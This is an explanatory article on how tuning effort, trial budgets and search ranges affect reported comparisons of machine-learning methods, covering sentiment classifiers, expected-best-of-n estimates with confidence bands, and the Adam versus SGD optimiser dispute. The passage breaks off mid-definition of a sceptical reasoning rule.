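If a classifier gets a share p of n test examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For logistic regression on Amazon, this is √(0.9156 × 0.0844/25,000), or 0.18 percentage points. It is also 0.18 points on IMDB. The Stanford test set has only 1,821 sentences, so the standard error there is 0.89 points.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about √2 times that of a single score. A difference should be roughly twice this larger standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, which is about 0.5 points on Amazon and IMDB and 2.5 on Stanford.

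| Dataset | Rival | Logistic regression minus rival | Beyond the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Best SVM | +0.86 | yes |
| Amazon | Best feed-forward network | +0.32 | no |
| Amazon | Bag-of-words CNN | −0.02 | no |
| Amazon | Sequential CNN | −0.66 | yes |
| IMDB | Best SVM | +1.02 | yes |
| IMDB | Best feed-forward network | +0.54 | barely |
| IMDB | Bag-of-words CNN | −0.18 | no |
| IMDB | Sequential CNN | −0.41 | no |
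| Stanford | SVM | +3.0 | yes |
| Stanford | Recursive neural tensor network | −3.0 | yes |
| Stanford | Paragraph vector | −5.4 | yes |

The 0.02-point difference on Amazon is five reviews out of 25,000, so "on par" is a fair description. But the sequential CNN's lead on Amazon is probably real.

Its lead on IMDB is harder to judge. Both classifiers saw the same test reviews and presumably got many of the same ones wrong, which makes the difference more certain than the calculation assuming independent errors suggests. The 0.41-point lead would be significant if the reviews that both got wrong made up at least 3.5% of the test set. That seems quite likely, since each got about 9% wrong, but checking it would require the individual predictions.

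The other leads in the study also vary in size. On the Congress votes, logistic regression beat the best earlier method by 0.92 points, a difference of about four speech segments. On 20 newsgroups, it beat the best earlier method by 3.84 points, which is far too much to be sampling error.

### The rivals' scores were copied

Yogatama and Smith ran the search only for logistic regression and took the other scores from earlier papers. This reduced logistic regression's tuning shortfall, but the other methods' shortfalls remained unknown. The results are good evidence that published linear baselines had been under-tuned, but they can't show that logistic regression and CNNs are equally good, because the same search might have raised the CNNs' scores too.

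Johnson and Zhang did tune their baselines, choosing the regularisation of every method, including the SVM, on development data. But they kept only the 30,000 most frequent n-grams and used the logarithm of each n-gram's frequency, and both choices turned out to lower accuracy.

We know this because they changed them. In the conference version of the same paper, Johnson and Zhang (2015) used binary weighting for the reviews and kept all n-grams, up to 5 million. They also improved the CNNs with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's features during training, and with a rescaling step. Every score rose:

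| Method | Amazon, 2014 | Amazon, 2015 | IMDB, 2014 | IMDB, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SVM | 90.70 | 91.29 | 89.83 | 90.58 |
| Best feed-forward network | 91.24 | 91.52 | 90.31 | 90.83 |
| Bag-of-words CNN | 91.58 | 91.61 | 91.03 | 91.34 |
| Sequential CNN | 92.22 | 92.36 | 91.26 | 91.61 |

The SVM gained more than the sequential CNN on both datasets, so the CNN's lead shrank from 1.52 to 1.07 points on Amazon and from 1.43 to 1.03 on IMDB. The SVM's larger shortfall therefore accounted for between a quarter and a third of the original lead. The remaining lead is evidence that the CNN was better on these datasets.

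The new scores also make the logistic regression result less impressive, even though logistic regression's own scores didn't change. On each dataset, it now leads the SVM by only 0.27 points, which is within sampling error, and trails the sequential CNN by about 0.8 points, which is more than sampling error would explain. It now closes only roughly a quarter of the gap between the SVM and the CNN.

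Yogatama and Smith note that Johnson and Zhang hadn't considered binary weighting, but the cap on n-grams seems to have mattered more. With n-grams of up to three words, switching to binary weighting raised the SVM's accuracy by 0.24 points on IMDB and 0.16 on Amazon, while lifting the cap added another 0.72 and 0.45. These figures assume that nothing else changed between the two versions. The cap wasn't one of the seven hyperparameters, but Yogatama and Smith did no preprocessing except converting text to lower case, so they presumably kept every n-gram and avoided the loss of accuracy without having to tune the cap.

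Yogatama and Smith's search space also left out Wang and Manning's naive Bayes rescaling, a weighting that would have helped logistic regression further. Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues (2014) reimplemented it in *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* and report 91.87% on IMDB for logistic regression with n-grams of up to three words. That is 1.02 points above Yogatama and Smith's result and slightly above the improved sequential CNN.

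Johnson and Zhang tested the same classifier on Amazon, where it scored 91.89%, below the sequential CNN's 92.36%. On news topics, its error rate was 14.0%, well above the 10.7% of an SVM with the same n-grams. Johnson and Zhang also built larger networks with several convolution layers side by side. The best reached 92.33% on IMDB and 92.86% on Amazon, partly by using the rescaled n-grams as an extra input. So a wider search space could have put logistic regression level with a simple CNN on IMDB, but the larger networks would still have been ahead.

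### How much a CNN's score depends on its own settings

Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how a CNN's settings affect its performance on nine sentence-classification datasets, including the two-class Stanford data. They started from a standard one-layer CNN and changed one setting at a time. For each configuration, they ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times and averaged the results.

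These are the lowest and highest average accuracies on the Stanford data:

| Setting varied | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Window width, 1 to 30 words | 82.59 (1 word) | 85.60 (10 words) |
| Units per window width, 10 to 2,000 | 84.26 (10) | 85.75 (1,000) |
| Dropout rate, 0 to 0.9 | 84.49 (0.9) | 85.69 (0.1) |
| Highest scores kept per unit, 1 to 20 | 84.02 (15) | 85.53 (1) |

Changing the window width alone moved the score by 3 points, as much as Yogatama and Smith's logistic regression gained over the SVM. But the low scores mostly came from extreme values. The standard configuration, which combines widths of three, four and five words, averaged 85.49%, and no single change in the table raised that by as much as 0.3 points. A researcher who started with that configuration would have gained little from tuning these settings one at a time, though tuning them jointly might have helped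 more.

Changing the CNN's input had a larger effect. The standard CNN represents words by vectors that another program had already learned from 100 billion words of news. When Zhang and Wallace replaced these with inputs that only identify each word, accuracy fell from about 85.5% to 79.80%. Logistic regression with single words and bigrams scored 81.06% on the same data, 1.3 points above the CNN without learned vectors and 4.4 points below the standard CNN.

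Using pretrained vectors is a choice of setting, but it also gives a model extra information, which logistic regression can use too. When Zhang and Wallace added the average of a sentence's word vectors to its n-gram features, logistic regression's score rose to 83.23%. In this fairer comparison, where both models used pretrained vectors, the CNN's lead fell by about half, to 2.3 points.

A CNN's accuracy also varies with the random numbers used in training. Over 100 repetitions of the same cross-validation, the standard CNN's average accuracy on the Stanford data ranged from 85.03% to 85.90%, and on some other datasets the range was about 1.5 points. Each average covers ten folds, so single runs probably vary more. The sampling errors calculated above don't include this variation. A single published CNN score may come from a lucky or unlucky run, whereas logistic regression has one minimum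 that a solver will approach every time.

### Errors in the published record

Yogatama and Smith's logistic regression search can't be reproduced exactly, because the tolerances they report fall outside the range they say they searched. They give the range as 0.00001 to 0.001, but the eight reported tolerances run from 0.007 to 0.098, which is 7 to 98 times the upper limit. Either the range or the reported values must be wrong, and both are the same in the version they published with Lingpeng Kong at the EMNLP conference in September 2015. The effect on accuracy is probably small, given how little tolerance mattered in the experiments described earlier.

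Both versions also credit the IMDB SVM scores to Wang and Manning. In the first version these are 88.69%, 89.83% and 89.62%, for n-grams of up to one, two and three words. They correspond exactly to the error rates of 11.31%, 10.17% and 10.38% that Johnson and Zhang reported in 2014. Wang and Manning's own bigram SVM scored 89.16%. The mistake made logistic regression look worse, since the scores Yogatama and Smith used are higher than Wang and Manning's. With Wang and Manning's bigram SVM as the baseline, logistic regression would have closed 80% of the gap instead of 71%.

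The EMNLP version updates the competing methods' scores but adds two errors. Its Amazon score for the sequential CNN, 92.52%, belongs to a larger network with two parallel convolution layers, which the comparison excludes according to a footnote. It also lists training set sizes as test set sizes. Using 6,920 sentences as the size of the Stanford test set gives a standard error of 0.46 points, about half the true figure.

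Franceschi and colleagues cite the EMNLP paper but reprint the Amazon table from the first version, which has weaker SVMs. They also misreport the training method. Yogatama and Smith trained logistic regression with LIBLINEAR's trust-region Newton solver, which limits the size of each step, not with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time. Stochastic gradient descent needs a learning rate, so the error might leave a reader wondering why the hyperparameter search didn't include one.

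### The paragraph vector result

The top method in the Stanford table, Le and Mikolov's paragraph vector, has a much larger problem. It learns a list of numbers for each text by training them to help predict the words in that text, and a classifier then uses those numbers as features. On IMDB, Le and Mikolov reported about 92.6% accuracy (a 7.42% error rate), against 91.2% for the best earlier result. Yogatama and Smith left this score out of their IMDB comparison because the method also learns from 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

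When Mesnil and colleagues tried to reproduce the original result, they got 88.73%. Tomas Mikolov co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference. On the advice of Quoc Le, Mikolov's co-author on the original paper, the team replaced negative sampling, which trains the model to tell the real word from a few random ones, with hierarchical softmax, which predicts a word through a series of two-way choices.

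This reproduced the 92.6%, but only when they left the training and test data unshuffled, and they called the result invalid. They don't explain how the order raised the score, but if positive and negative reviews come in separate blocks, a review's position indicates its label, and vectors learned in that order could pick this up.

The 3.9-point difference is more than twice the gap between the SVM and the sequential CNN in the IMDB table. Part of it may come from the classifier, since Mesnil and colleagues used a linear one on top of the vectors, while Le and Mikolov used a small neural network and found that it worked better. Le and Mikolov also report that changing the window size between 5 and 12 words moved the error rate by 0.7 points. Whatever the classifier or window size, a score should not depend on the order of the test data. At 88.73%, the method with the reported record would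 rank below Wang and Manning's SVM with bigrams.

Mesnil and colleagues didn't test the Stanford data, so the paragraph vector's 87.8% there may be correct. But it isn't directly comparable with the logistic regression result, because Le and Mikolov also trained on labelled phrases from within the sentences, while Yogatama and Smith list only 6,920 training examples, all whole sentences. Excluding the paragraph vector, the best result is the recursive neural tensor network's 85.4%, and tuned logistic regression closed half of the gap between the SVM and that network.

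## Why can the winner depend on how many settings are tried?

Yogatama and Smith stopped after 30 trials per dataset. More trials can raise the best validation score but never lower it, and the score rises faster for some methods than for others. A method that does well with almost any settings gets close to its best score within a few trials, while a method that needs a rare combination may take dozens. Two researchers who compare the same methods on the same data can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one runs five trials per method and the other runs fifty.

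### The expected best of n trials

Suppose random search draws n configurations independently. Let V be the validation score of one random configuration. The best of the n scores is at most v only if all of them are, so

P(best ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ

The probability that the best score is exactly v is P(best ≤ v) minus P(best < v). Multiplying this by v and summing over all possible scores gives the expected best validation score:

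E[best of n] = Σᵥ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

Suppose a random configuration of method A scores 86 or 84 with equal probability, and a random configuration of method B scores 90 with probability 0.1 and 80 otherwise. A's best score after n trials is 84 only if all n trials score 84, which has probability 0.5ⁿ, so its expected best is 86 − 2(0.5)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, B's expected best is 90 − 10(0.9)ⁿ.

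| Trials | A, expected best | B, expected best | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.00 | 81.00 | A |
| 4 | 85.88 | 83.44 | A |
| 8 | 85.99 | 85.70 | A |
| 9 | 86.00 | 86.13 | B |
| 20 | 86.00 | 88.78 | B |
| 50 | 86.00 | 89.95 | B |

A leads with eight or fewer trials, and B leads with nine or more. The terms subtracted from 86 and 90 are the expected tuning shortfalls. After eight trials, A's expected shortfall is below 0.01 and B's is still 4.3, so giving both methods the same number of trials doesn't make their shortfalls equal.

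The winner of a single comparison can also differ from the winner on average. B's best score is always 80 or 90, and from seven trials onwards it is more likely to be 90. Someone who runs each search once, with seven or eight trials, will therefore probably see B win, even though A has the higher expected best score. At nine trials, B has the higher average, but 39% of its searches still end at 80.

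### Estimating the curve from one search

Measuring the expected best score directly would require repeating the whole search many times. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, pointed out that one random search is enough to estimate it. If the search ran N trials, the share that scored at most v estimates P(V ≤ v), and the formula then gives an expected best score for every budget from 1 to N. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already derived the same expectation for comparing network architectures. The equation printed in *Show Your Work* uses the share among n trials, but it should use the share among all N. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) restates the derivation because of inaccuracies in the original.

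The estimate requires independent trials, so it wouldn't work for Yogatama and Smith's search, which used earlier results to choose each new configuration. It also never exceeds the best score observed, and it gives no information about budgets larger than N.

### Logistic regression against a CNN, in trials and in seconds

Dodge and colleagues applied this to the five-class version of the Stanford sentiment data, which grades sentences from very negative to very positive. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression on n-grams and a CNN with pretrained word vectors. Logistic regression had the higher expected best accuracy for budgets below about 10 trials, and the CNN had the higher one for larger budgets. Over all 50 trials, the CNN's best validation accuracy was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression.

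That final lead of 0.7 points is only about eight of the 1,101 validation sentences, and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. Both the CNN's lead and the exact budget at which the curves cross could easily be due to chance. It is still plausible that a well-tuned CNN is better, because Zhang and Wallace's standard CNN beat logistic regression by 4.4 points on the two-class data.

Counting trials also treats a logistic regression trial and a CNN trial as equally expensive. In fact a logistic regression run took 1.56 seconds on a CPU, while a CNN run took 39 seconds on a GPU, or 25 times as long. This is how many trials each method could complete in the same time:

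| Time | Logistic regression trials | CNN trials |
|---|---|---|
| 39 seconds | 25 | 1 |
| 78 seconds | 50 | 2 |
| 6.5 minutes | 250 | 10 |
| 32.5 minutes | 1,250 | 50 |

When the budget is counted in trials, the CNN draws level with logistic regression at 10 trials. Logistic regression could finish 250 trials in the time the CNN takes to run those 10, so the curves cross later when the budget is measured in time. How much later depends on how much logistic regression would improve after its 50th trial, and Dodge and colleagues didn't run those trials. After 16 trials, or 10.4 minutes, the CNN's expected best was 39.5%, still below the 39.8% that logistic regression reached within 78 seconds. But the whole CNN search takes only about half an hour, so the comparison at small budgets hardly matters here for anyone with a GPU.

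The logistic regression search may have been too narrow. Dodge and colleagues write that they used bounds suggested by Yogatama and Smith, but they list regularisation values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Yogatama and Smith searched up to 100,000, and their best values ranged from 10 to 147. If both papers' values are LIBLINEAR's C, the later search excluded all eight of the earlier best values, and 39.8% may understate what logistic regression can do.

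I doubt that this reduced accuracy much. The best value Dodge and colleagues found was 0.13. If accuracy had still been rising at the upper limit, the best value in 50 trials would more likely have been close to 1. The two sets of values also may not be on the same scale. If the 0.13 is a penalty strength α, it corresponds to a C of 7.7, near the 10 that Yogatama and Smith's search found for the two-class Stanford data. And if Yogatama and Smith scaled their vectors to length 1, which strengthens the penalty, then for a sentence with 39 different n-grams, a C of 10 would act like a C of about 0.26 on unscaled vectors, which is inside the later range.

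### Larger models and published scores

The cost of a trial matters more for larger models. ELMo is a pretrained language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. A researcher can freeze it and train only a classifier on top, or fine-tune it, which means training ELMo's own parameters as well. Peters, Ruder and Smith had found in 2019 that freezing was preferable. Dodge and colleagues compared both options with GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, using 50 trials each on the two-class Stanford data:

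| Word vectors | Time per run | Best validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 27 minutes | 87.6 |
| GloVe and frozen ELMo | 1.9 hours | 91.4 |
| GloVe and fine-tuned ELMo | 4.5 hours | 92.2 |

GloVe alone was the best choice for budgets under two hours, frozen ELMo between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo for much larger budgets such as ten days. So the earlier conclusion held for only some budgets. GloVe's win at the smallest budgets is almost automatic, since a single run with frozen ELMo takes nearly two hours. Fine-tuning's advantage at large budgets is less certain, because its final lead of 0.8 points amounts to only seven of the 872 validation sentences. The fine-tuned runs also used a different GPU, so the times aren't strictly comparable.

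Researchers can also use the curve to estimate how many random trials it would take to reach a published score. Dodge and colleagues did this for SciTail, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence supports another. The paper that introduced SciTail compared four models and concluded that its own graph-based model, DGEM, was the best. On average, the simple n-gram baseline needed only two random trials to match its published score, while DGEM needed 20 to match its own. We would expect this if the original researchers had tuned DGEM much more than the baseline.

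With 100 trials each, all four models improved substantially on their published scores, and DGEM lost its lead. The best validation accuracies were 82.8% for ESIM, which reads the sentences as sequences, 82.7% for DAM, which ignores word order, and 81.2% for both DGEM and the n-gram baseline. The validation set has only 1,304 examples, so even the largest of these gaps could be sampling error. The results therefore undermine the claim that DGEM was the best model, but they don't establish that ESIM is. Dodge and colleagues chose the search ranges themselves because the original paper didn't report any, and they acknowledge that other ranges could give different results.

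Reaching a published score can also take a lot of computing time. For BiDAF, a question-answering network, the expected best score matched the published one after 55 trials, or about 18 days on one GPU. Dodge and colleagues list a run time of 8.8 hours elsewhere, which would make it 20 days. These figures roughly estimate how long someone without tuning experience would need. The original researchers may have needed less time, because they may have found good settings by hand, using experience that a random search lacks. The BiDAF paper doesn't report how its settings were tuned, and only 10% of the 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled gave the number of trials.

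### Why the simple estimate is too low

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimate from a single search is too low on average for any budget above one trial, unless every configuration gets the same score.

Suppose a search has run three trials, which scored 80, 82 and 90, and we want the expected best of two. The formula is equivalent to drawing two of the three scores with replacement. Of the nine equally likely draws, one has a best score of 80, three have 82 and five have 90, so the average is 86.2. But three of the nine draws pick the same trial twice, so the second pick cannot improve on the first. Tang and colleagues instead average over the three possible pairs of distinct trials, which have best scores of 82, 90 and 90, for an average of 87.3.

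For N scores in ascending order, the j-th is the best in C(j−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible sets of n trials, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The corrected estimate is therefore

Σⱼ vⱼ · C(j−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

Averaged over many possible searches, this equals the true expected best.

The error is larger for methods that are hard to tune, so it can change which method wins. Suppose we run nine trials each of the invented methods A and B and use the uncorrected formula to estimate each method's expected best result from nine trials. The estimate for A averages 85.96, close to the true value of 86.00. The estimate for B averages only 84.59, although the true value is 86.13. On average, the formula puts A ahead by 1.4 points, although B is actually ahead.

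Tang and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a simulation based on real tuning results for two neural networks that classify news articles. They compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a simple network, with an LSTM, which reads text word by word and was harder to tune. With searches of 25 trials, the average estimate put the MLP ahead at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, even though the LSTM was ahead at those budgets.

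Dodge and colleagues examined both estimates in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) and found that neither the uncorrected nor the corrected one is always closer to the truth. In the three-score example, the correction raises the weight on the top score from 5/9 to 6/9, so one lucky trial has more influence. Neither estimate can account for good configurations that the search missed, so if all nine of B's trials score 80, both estimates are 80.

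### How many trials a comparison needs

With a margin of error, readers would at least know about this problem. Researchers often estimate one with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed trials with replacement and measures how much the answer changes. But resampling can never produce a score above the best one observed. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with 50 trials, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true expected best score 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20.

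Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, showed that a comparison can be badly misleading because its result can depend on which trials are sampled. They took two samples of 25 trials per method from Tang and colleagues' tuning data. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 trials by the original estimate and after 13 by the corrected one. In the other, it never overtook the MLP.

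They then developed the first valid confidence bands for these curves. The bands work because a random search limits how common better configurations can be, whatever machine learning method is being tuned and however its scores are distributed. Suppose a share s of all configurations would beat the best one found in 50 trials. The probability that all 50 trials missed them is (1 − s)⁵⁰, which is 5% when s is 5.8%. So after 50 trials, as many as 5.8% of configurations could plausibly be better, and we don't know by how much. If they were that common, a new search of 12 trials would find one more often than not. At this confidence level, 50 trials therefore can't put an upper limit on the typical best score for budgets of 12 or more.

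The full method applies similar reasoning to every score in the search, not only the best. This gives upper and lower limits on P(V ≤ v) that hold for all v at once with the chosen confidence. Raising these limits to the power n gives the limits for the best of n trials. Lourie and colleagues prefer to plot the median best score, which half of all searches would exceed, because a small chance of a very high score affects the mean much more than the median.

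They found that an 80% confidence band needs about 6.25 trials for every trial of budget it covers, so 50 trials can bound only the first eight points of a curve. The curves for Dodge and colleagues' two methods cross at about 10 trials, just outside that range. At that rate, comparing the methods at a budget of 50 would take more than 300 trials of each.

Smaller searches can still settle a comparison if the gap is large. Lourie and colleagues compared the language model DeBERTa with its newer version, DeBERTaV3, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With 48 trials each, the 80% bands didn't overlap. They call this strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 is better at all budgets, though by their own rule the upper limit on DeBERTa's curve extends to only about eight trials.

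Extending the bands further requires an assumption about the scores. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, assume that the error near the best configuration is shaped like a bowl, plus random noise from training. If γ hyperparameters matter near the optimum and we ignore the noise, the configurations whose error is within ε of the minimum fill a region whose width in each of those γ directions is proportional to √ε. The chance that a random trial lands in this region is proportional to its volume, and therefore to ε^(γ/2). Halving the gap between the lowest error found and the minimum therefore takes about 2^(γ/2) times as many trials, which is twice as many if two hyperparameters matter and eight times as many if six do.

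They tested this with 1,024 trials each on a small language model, DeBERTaV3, and an image classifier. The predicted curve fitted well for the best 34% to 57% of configurations. With only 48 trials, the earlier bands were usable up to a budget of eight, while the new ones extended beyond 48. However, the new bands depend on the bowl shape, and a researcher must judge from a plot where it begins.

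The number of trials needed also depends on the size of the model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that 7.9% of random configurations of a language model with 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. With 134 million parameters and more training data, 28.1% did. A researcher would need 37 trials for the small model and 10 for the larger one to have a 95% chance of finding such a configuration.

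This matters because researchers often compare designs on small models to save money. They may fit a scaling law, a curve that predicts the loss of larger models from results on smaller ones. Lourie and colleagues couldn't see the law when they tried 4 hyperparameter configurations per model size, and couldn't estimate it reliably with 16. With 64, the law was clear but their estimate of it was imprecise. With 256, the estimate was accurate.

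They then compared two placements of the normalisation layers in a transformer, the standard language-model architecture. Pre-norm puts them before each sublayer, and post-norm, the original design, puts them after. Post-norm was harder to tune. It got about four times as many tuning trials as pre-norm at the two smaller model sizes and the same number at the largest, but pre-norm still improved faster with size over the range they tested. Unequal tuning is therefore unlikely to explain pre-norm's advantage in that range. For much larger models, the predicted winner depended on how they fitted the curves. The fits predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design could have its own minimum loss, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both had the same minimum.

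## Why can the winner depend on which range of settings is searched?

More trials don't help if the good settings lie outside the search space. A well-known example is a dispute about optimisers, the rules that update a neural network's parameters during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter by the learning rate times its gradient. Momentum, or Heavy Ball, follows a running sum of recent gradients instead. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp scale each parameter's step separately, taking relatively smaller steps where recent gradients have been large.

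In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) argued that models trained with adaptive optimisers do worse on new data than models trained with SGD. They trained VGG, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. SGD reached a test error of 7.65%, while the best adaptive optimiser, RMSProp, reached 9.60%. SGD also came first on one language-modelling task and two parsing tasks, though sometimes narrowly. On one parsing task it scored 91.24 and Adam 91.11.

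They also constructed a problem on which adaptive optimisers learn to classify every new example as positive. Each example has one feature equal to its label y (+1 or −1), two features that are always 1, and a few features that no other example shares. The adaptive optimisers give every weight the same size, τ, so a new example scores τ(y + 2), which is positive whatever its label. SGD puts more weight on the feature that equals the label and makes no mistakes, unless positive examples are rare.

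They tuned each optimiser carefully, trying a grid of learning rates, extending it whenever the best value was at an edge, and also tuning how the learning rate falls during training. They left the other settings at their defaults because they had found that the learning rate and its decay mattered most. Those other settings included Adam's ε, a tiny number, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

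In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code. They reproduced the original result with the original grid, but when they also tuned ε and the momentum setting, all four optimisers (SGD, momentum, RMSProp and Adam) reached nearly the same test error.

### How Adam can imitate momentum

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. With learning rate α, each step changes the parameter by

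−α · m / (√v + ε)

Suppose m and √v are both 0.01 for one parameter and both 1 for another. Momentum would move the second parameter 100 times as far as the first. What Adam does depends on ε:

| ε | Size of first parameter's step | Size of second parameter's step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | α | α | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0099α | 0.5α | 50.5 |
| 100 | 0.0001α | 0.0099α | 99 |

When ε is much larger than √v, Adam's step is close to −(α/ε)m, which is momentum with a step size of α/ε. (Adam averages gradients, while momentum usually sums them, but changing the learning rate can compensate for that constant factor.) The learning rate α has to increase with ε, or the steps become too small to train the model.

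A wide enough search over Adam's settings includes configurations that behave almost exactly like momentum. SGD is momentum with the momentum setting at zero, so momentum includes SGD. Choi and colleagues write these relationships as SGD ⊆ momentum ⊆ Adam. If a search finds the best configuration of each, Adam can't do worse than momentum, apart from noise.

Unless the difference is noise, a method that loses to one of its own special cases was under-tuned. RMSProp also includes SGD as a special case, so its best attainable accuracy is at least as high as SGD's, yet it trailed SGD by 1.95 points in the 2017 result. Apart from noise, tuning must therefore have left RMSProp further below its best attainable accuracy than it left SGD, by at least 1.95 points.

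The argument assumes full tuning, but a more general optimiser takes more trials to tune because it has more settings. The right combinations may also be hard to find. If α and ε each range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on a log scale, only about a tenth of random trials have α/ε between 0.1 and 10. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by searching over α/ε directly. On CIFAR-10, they then needed only 24 trials per optimiser to choose a final range and 16 more to search within it.

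### Is it still Adam?

The final range for ε in that experiment was 10⁶ to 10¹⁰. At such values Adam is effectively momentum, so its success there doesn't show that adaptive steps are harmless. Choi and colleagues define an optimiser as an update rule together with the settings that are free to vary. By that definition, Adam with ε fixed at its default and Adam with ε tuned are different optimisers, so the two papers don't contradict each other. But finding out whether adaptive steps hurt accuracy requires evidence from ordinary values of ε.

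Choi and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment, in which they lowered the learning rate linearly during training instead of halving it every 25 passes through the data, as the original code had. They kept ε at its default and tuned only the learning rate and its decay. All four optimisers again reached the same test error, within the error bars, so Adam could match SGD on this task even when it was properly adaptive. This is much stronger evidence against the 2017 conclusion than the result with a huge ε.

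On other tasks, adaptive steps helped. For a transformer language model, the final search covered values of Adam's ε from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, and Adam needed 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target error. For ImageNet, a large image dataset, the best result came from NAdam, a variant of Adam, with ε = 9,475. Across four tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude, so no single default would have suited them all.

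The rankings in a 2019 optimiser benchmark by Schneider and colleagues also changed when Choi and colleagues tuned more settings. When they tuned only the learning rate, as the benchmark had, Adam did worse than momentum on one image task, and SGD was slightly ahead of both on a language task. When they tuned every optimiser setting, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD on both tasks.

### Two grids, two conclusions

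Cooper and colleagues used the same dispute to show how easily one researcher could reach either conclusion. They trained VGG16, a 16-layer version of the network, on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Heavy Ball and Adam, running each configuration five times. Their first grid varied the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. With these settings, SGD and Heavy Ball clearly beat Adam. Their second grid also varied ε and included very large values, and the three optimisers performed about equally well. The first result supports the claim that non-adaptive optimisers do better, while the second contradicts it but doesn't show that Adam does better.

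In a second example, they trained a language model with Heavy Ball and with Nesterov momentum, a variant that computes the gradient slightly further ahead. Nesterov won when they searched learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball won when they searched only 10, 20, 30 and 40. The extra values evidently helped Nesterov more. The longer grid is the better guide here because it includes every value in the shorter one.

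In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) object that such replications are "proof by existence": one good configuration for Adam is enough to refute the original claim but doesn't show which optimiser is usually better. They mapped the accuracy difference between SGD with momentum and Adam across a range of learning rates and ε values. The learning rate explained almost all the variation in this difference, and ε had no significant effect.

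This doesn't conflict with the earlier results, because Bell and colleagues searched ε only between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁴. Adam can't behave like momentum in that range, and Cooper and colleagues found that Adam fell behind when ε was small. The map is also a weak guide to the better optimiser because each point compares the two at the same learning rate, whereas the best rate in the 2017 experiments was 0.5 for SGD and 0.0003 for Adam. Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimiser may matter little once each has a suitable learning rate, which fits the result with ε at its default.

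### Why a significance test misses the problem

The 2017 gap was too large to be explained by random initialisation. If the reported uncertainties of 0.14 and 0.19 points are standard deviations over the five runs, as in the paper's plots, the standard error of the difference is √((0.14² + 0.19²)/5), or about 0.11 points. The gap of 1.95 points is about 18 times as large. It was therefore statistically significant, yet it disappeared when the search space changed.

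A test of this kind compares two fixed configurations. Let s(λ) be the average score of configuration λ over many random seeds, the numbers that set a run's starting parameters and the order of its data. If the searches chose λ_A for method A and λ_B for method B, the test checks whether s(λ_A) − s(λ_B) differs from zero. But ranking the methods requires knowing whether A* exceeds B*, where A* and B* are the best scores the two methods could reach with full tuning. Running more seeds makes the estimate of s(λ_A) − s(λ_B) more precise, but it doesn't bring that difference closer to A* − B*. If the ranking is wrong because A's search space left out its good settings, more seeds will make the researcher more confident in that wrong ranking.

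*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) covers 731 pairings of an algorithm with a dataset, in tasks where a program learns to choose actions. Across the full search, hyperparameters caused more variation in the scores than random seeds did. It concludes that extra seeds "cannot compensate for an inadequately explored search space". The best configurations scored much closer to one another, so seeds presumably matter relatively more when both methods are already well tuned.

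Cooper and colleagues think a statistical model can't also cover the choice of search space, because researchers don't draw their grids at random from a known distribution, and nobody knows which distribution would represent the grids they might have used. They therefore use logic to deal with that choice.

### When a procedure can deceive

Imagine a demon who wants to mislead us about two optimisers. Within a fixed time budget, it may choose any allowed search space, run as many searches as it likes, and erase the results it doesn't want us to see. If it could lead us to conclude either that SGD beats Adam or the opposite, our conclusion depends on the demon's choices, and we don't know which optimiser is better. Honest researchers may choose their search spaces just as arbitrarily.

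To write this in symbols, let p be a claim such as "SGD beats Adam" and ¬p its negation. Bp means that we conclude p from the results in front of us. ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring it about in time t": some strategy is certain to succeed and takes at most t on average. A procedure is non-deceptive if, for every claim p,

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

The two CIFAR-10 grids violate this condition, since one leads to Bp and the other to B¬p.

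Cooper and colleagues then prove that a more sceptical way of drawing conclusions always satisfies it. Take any ordinary reasoner B, and define a sceptic B* who concludes p only if B concludes p and the demon couldn't have made B conclude ¬p:

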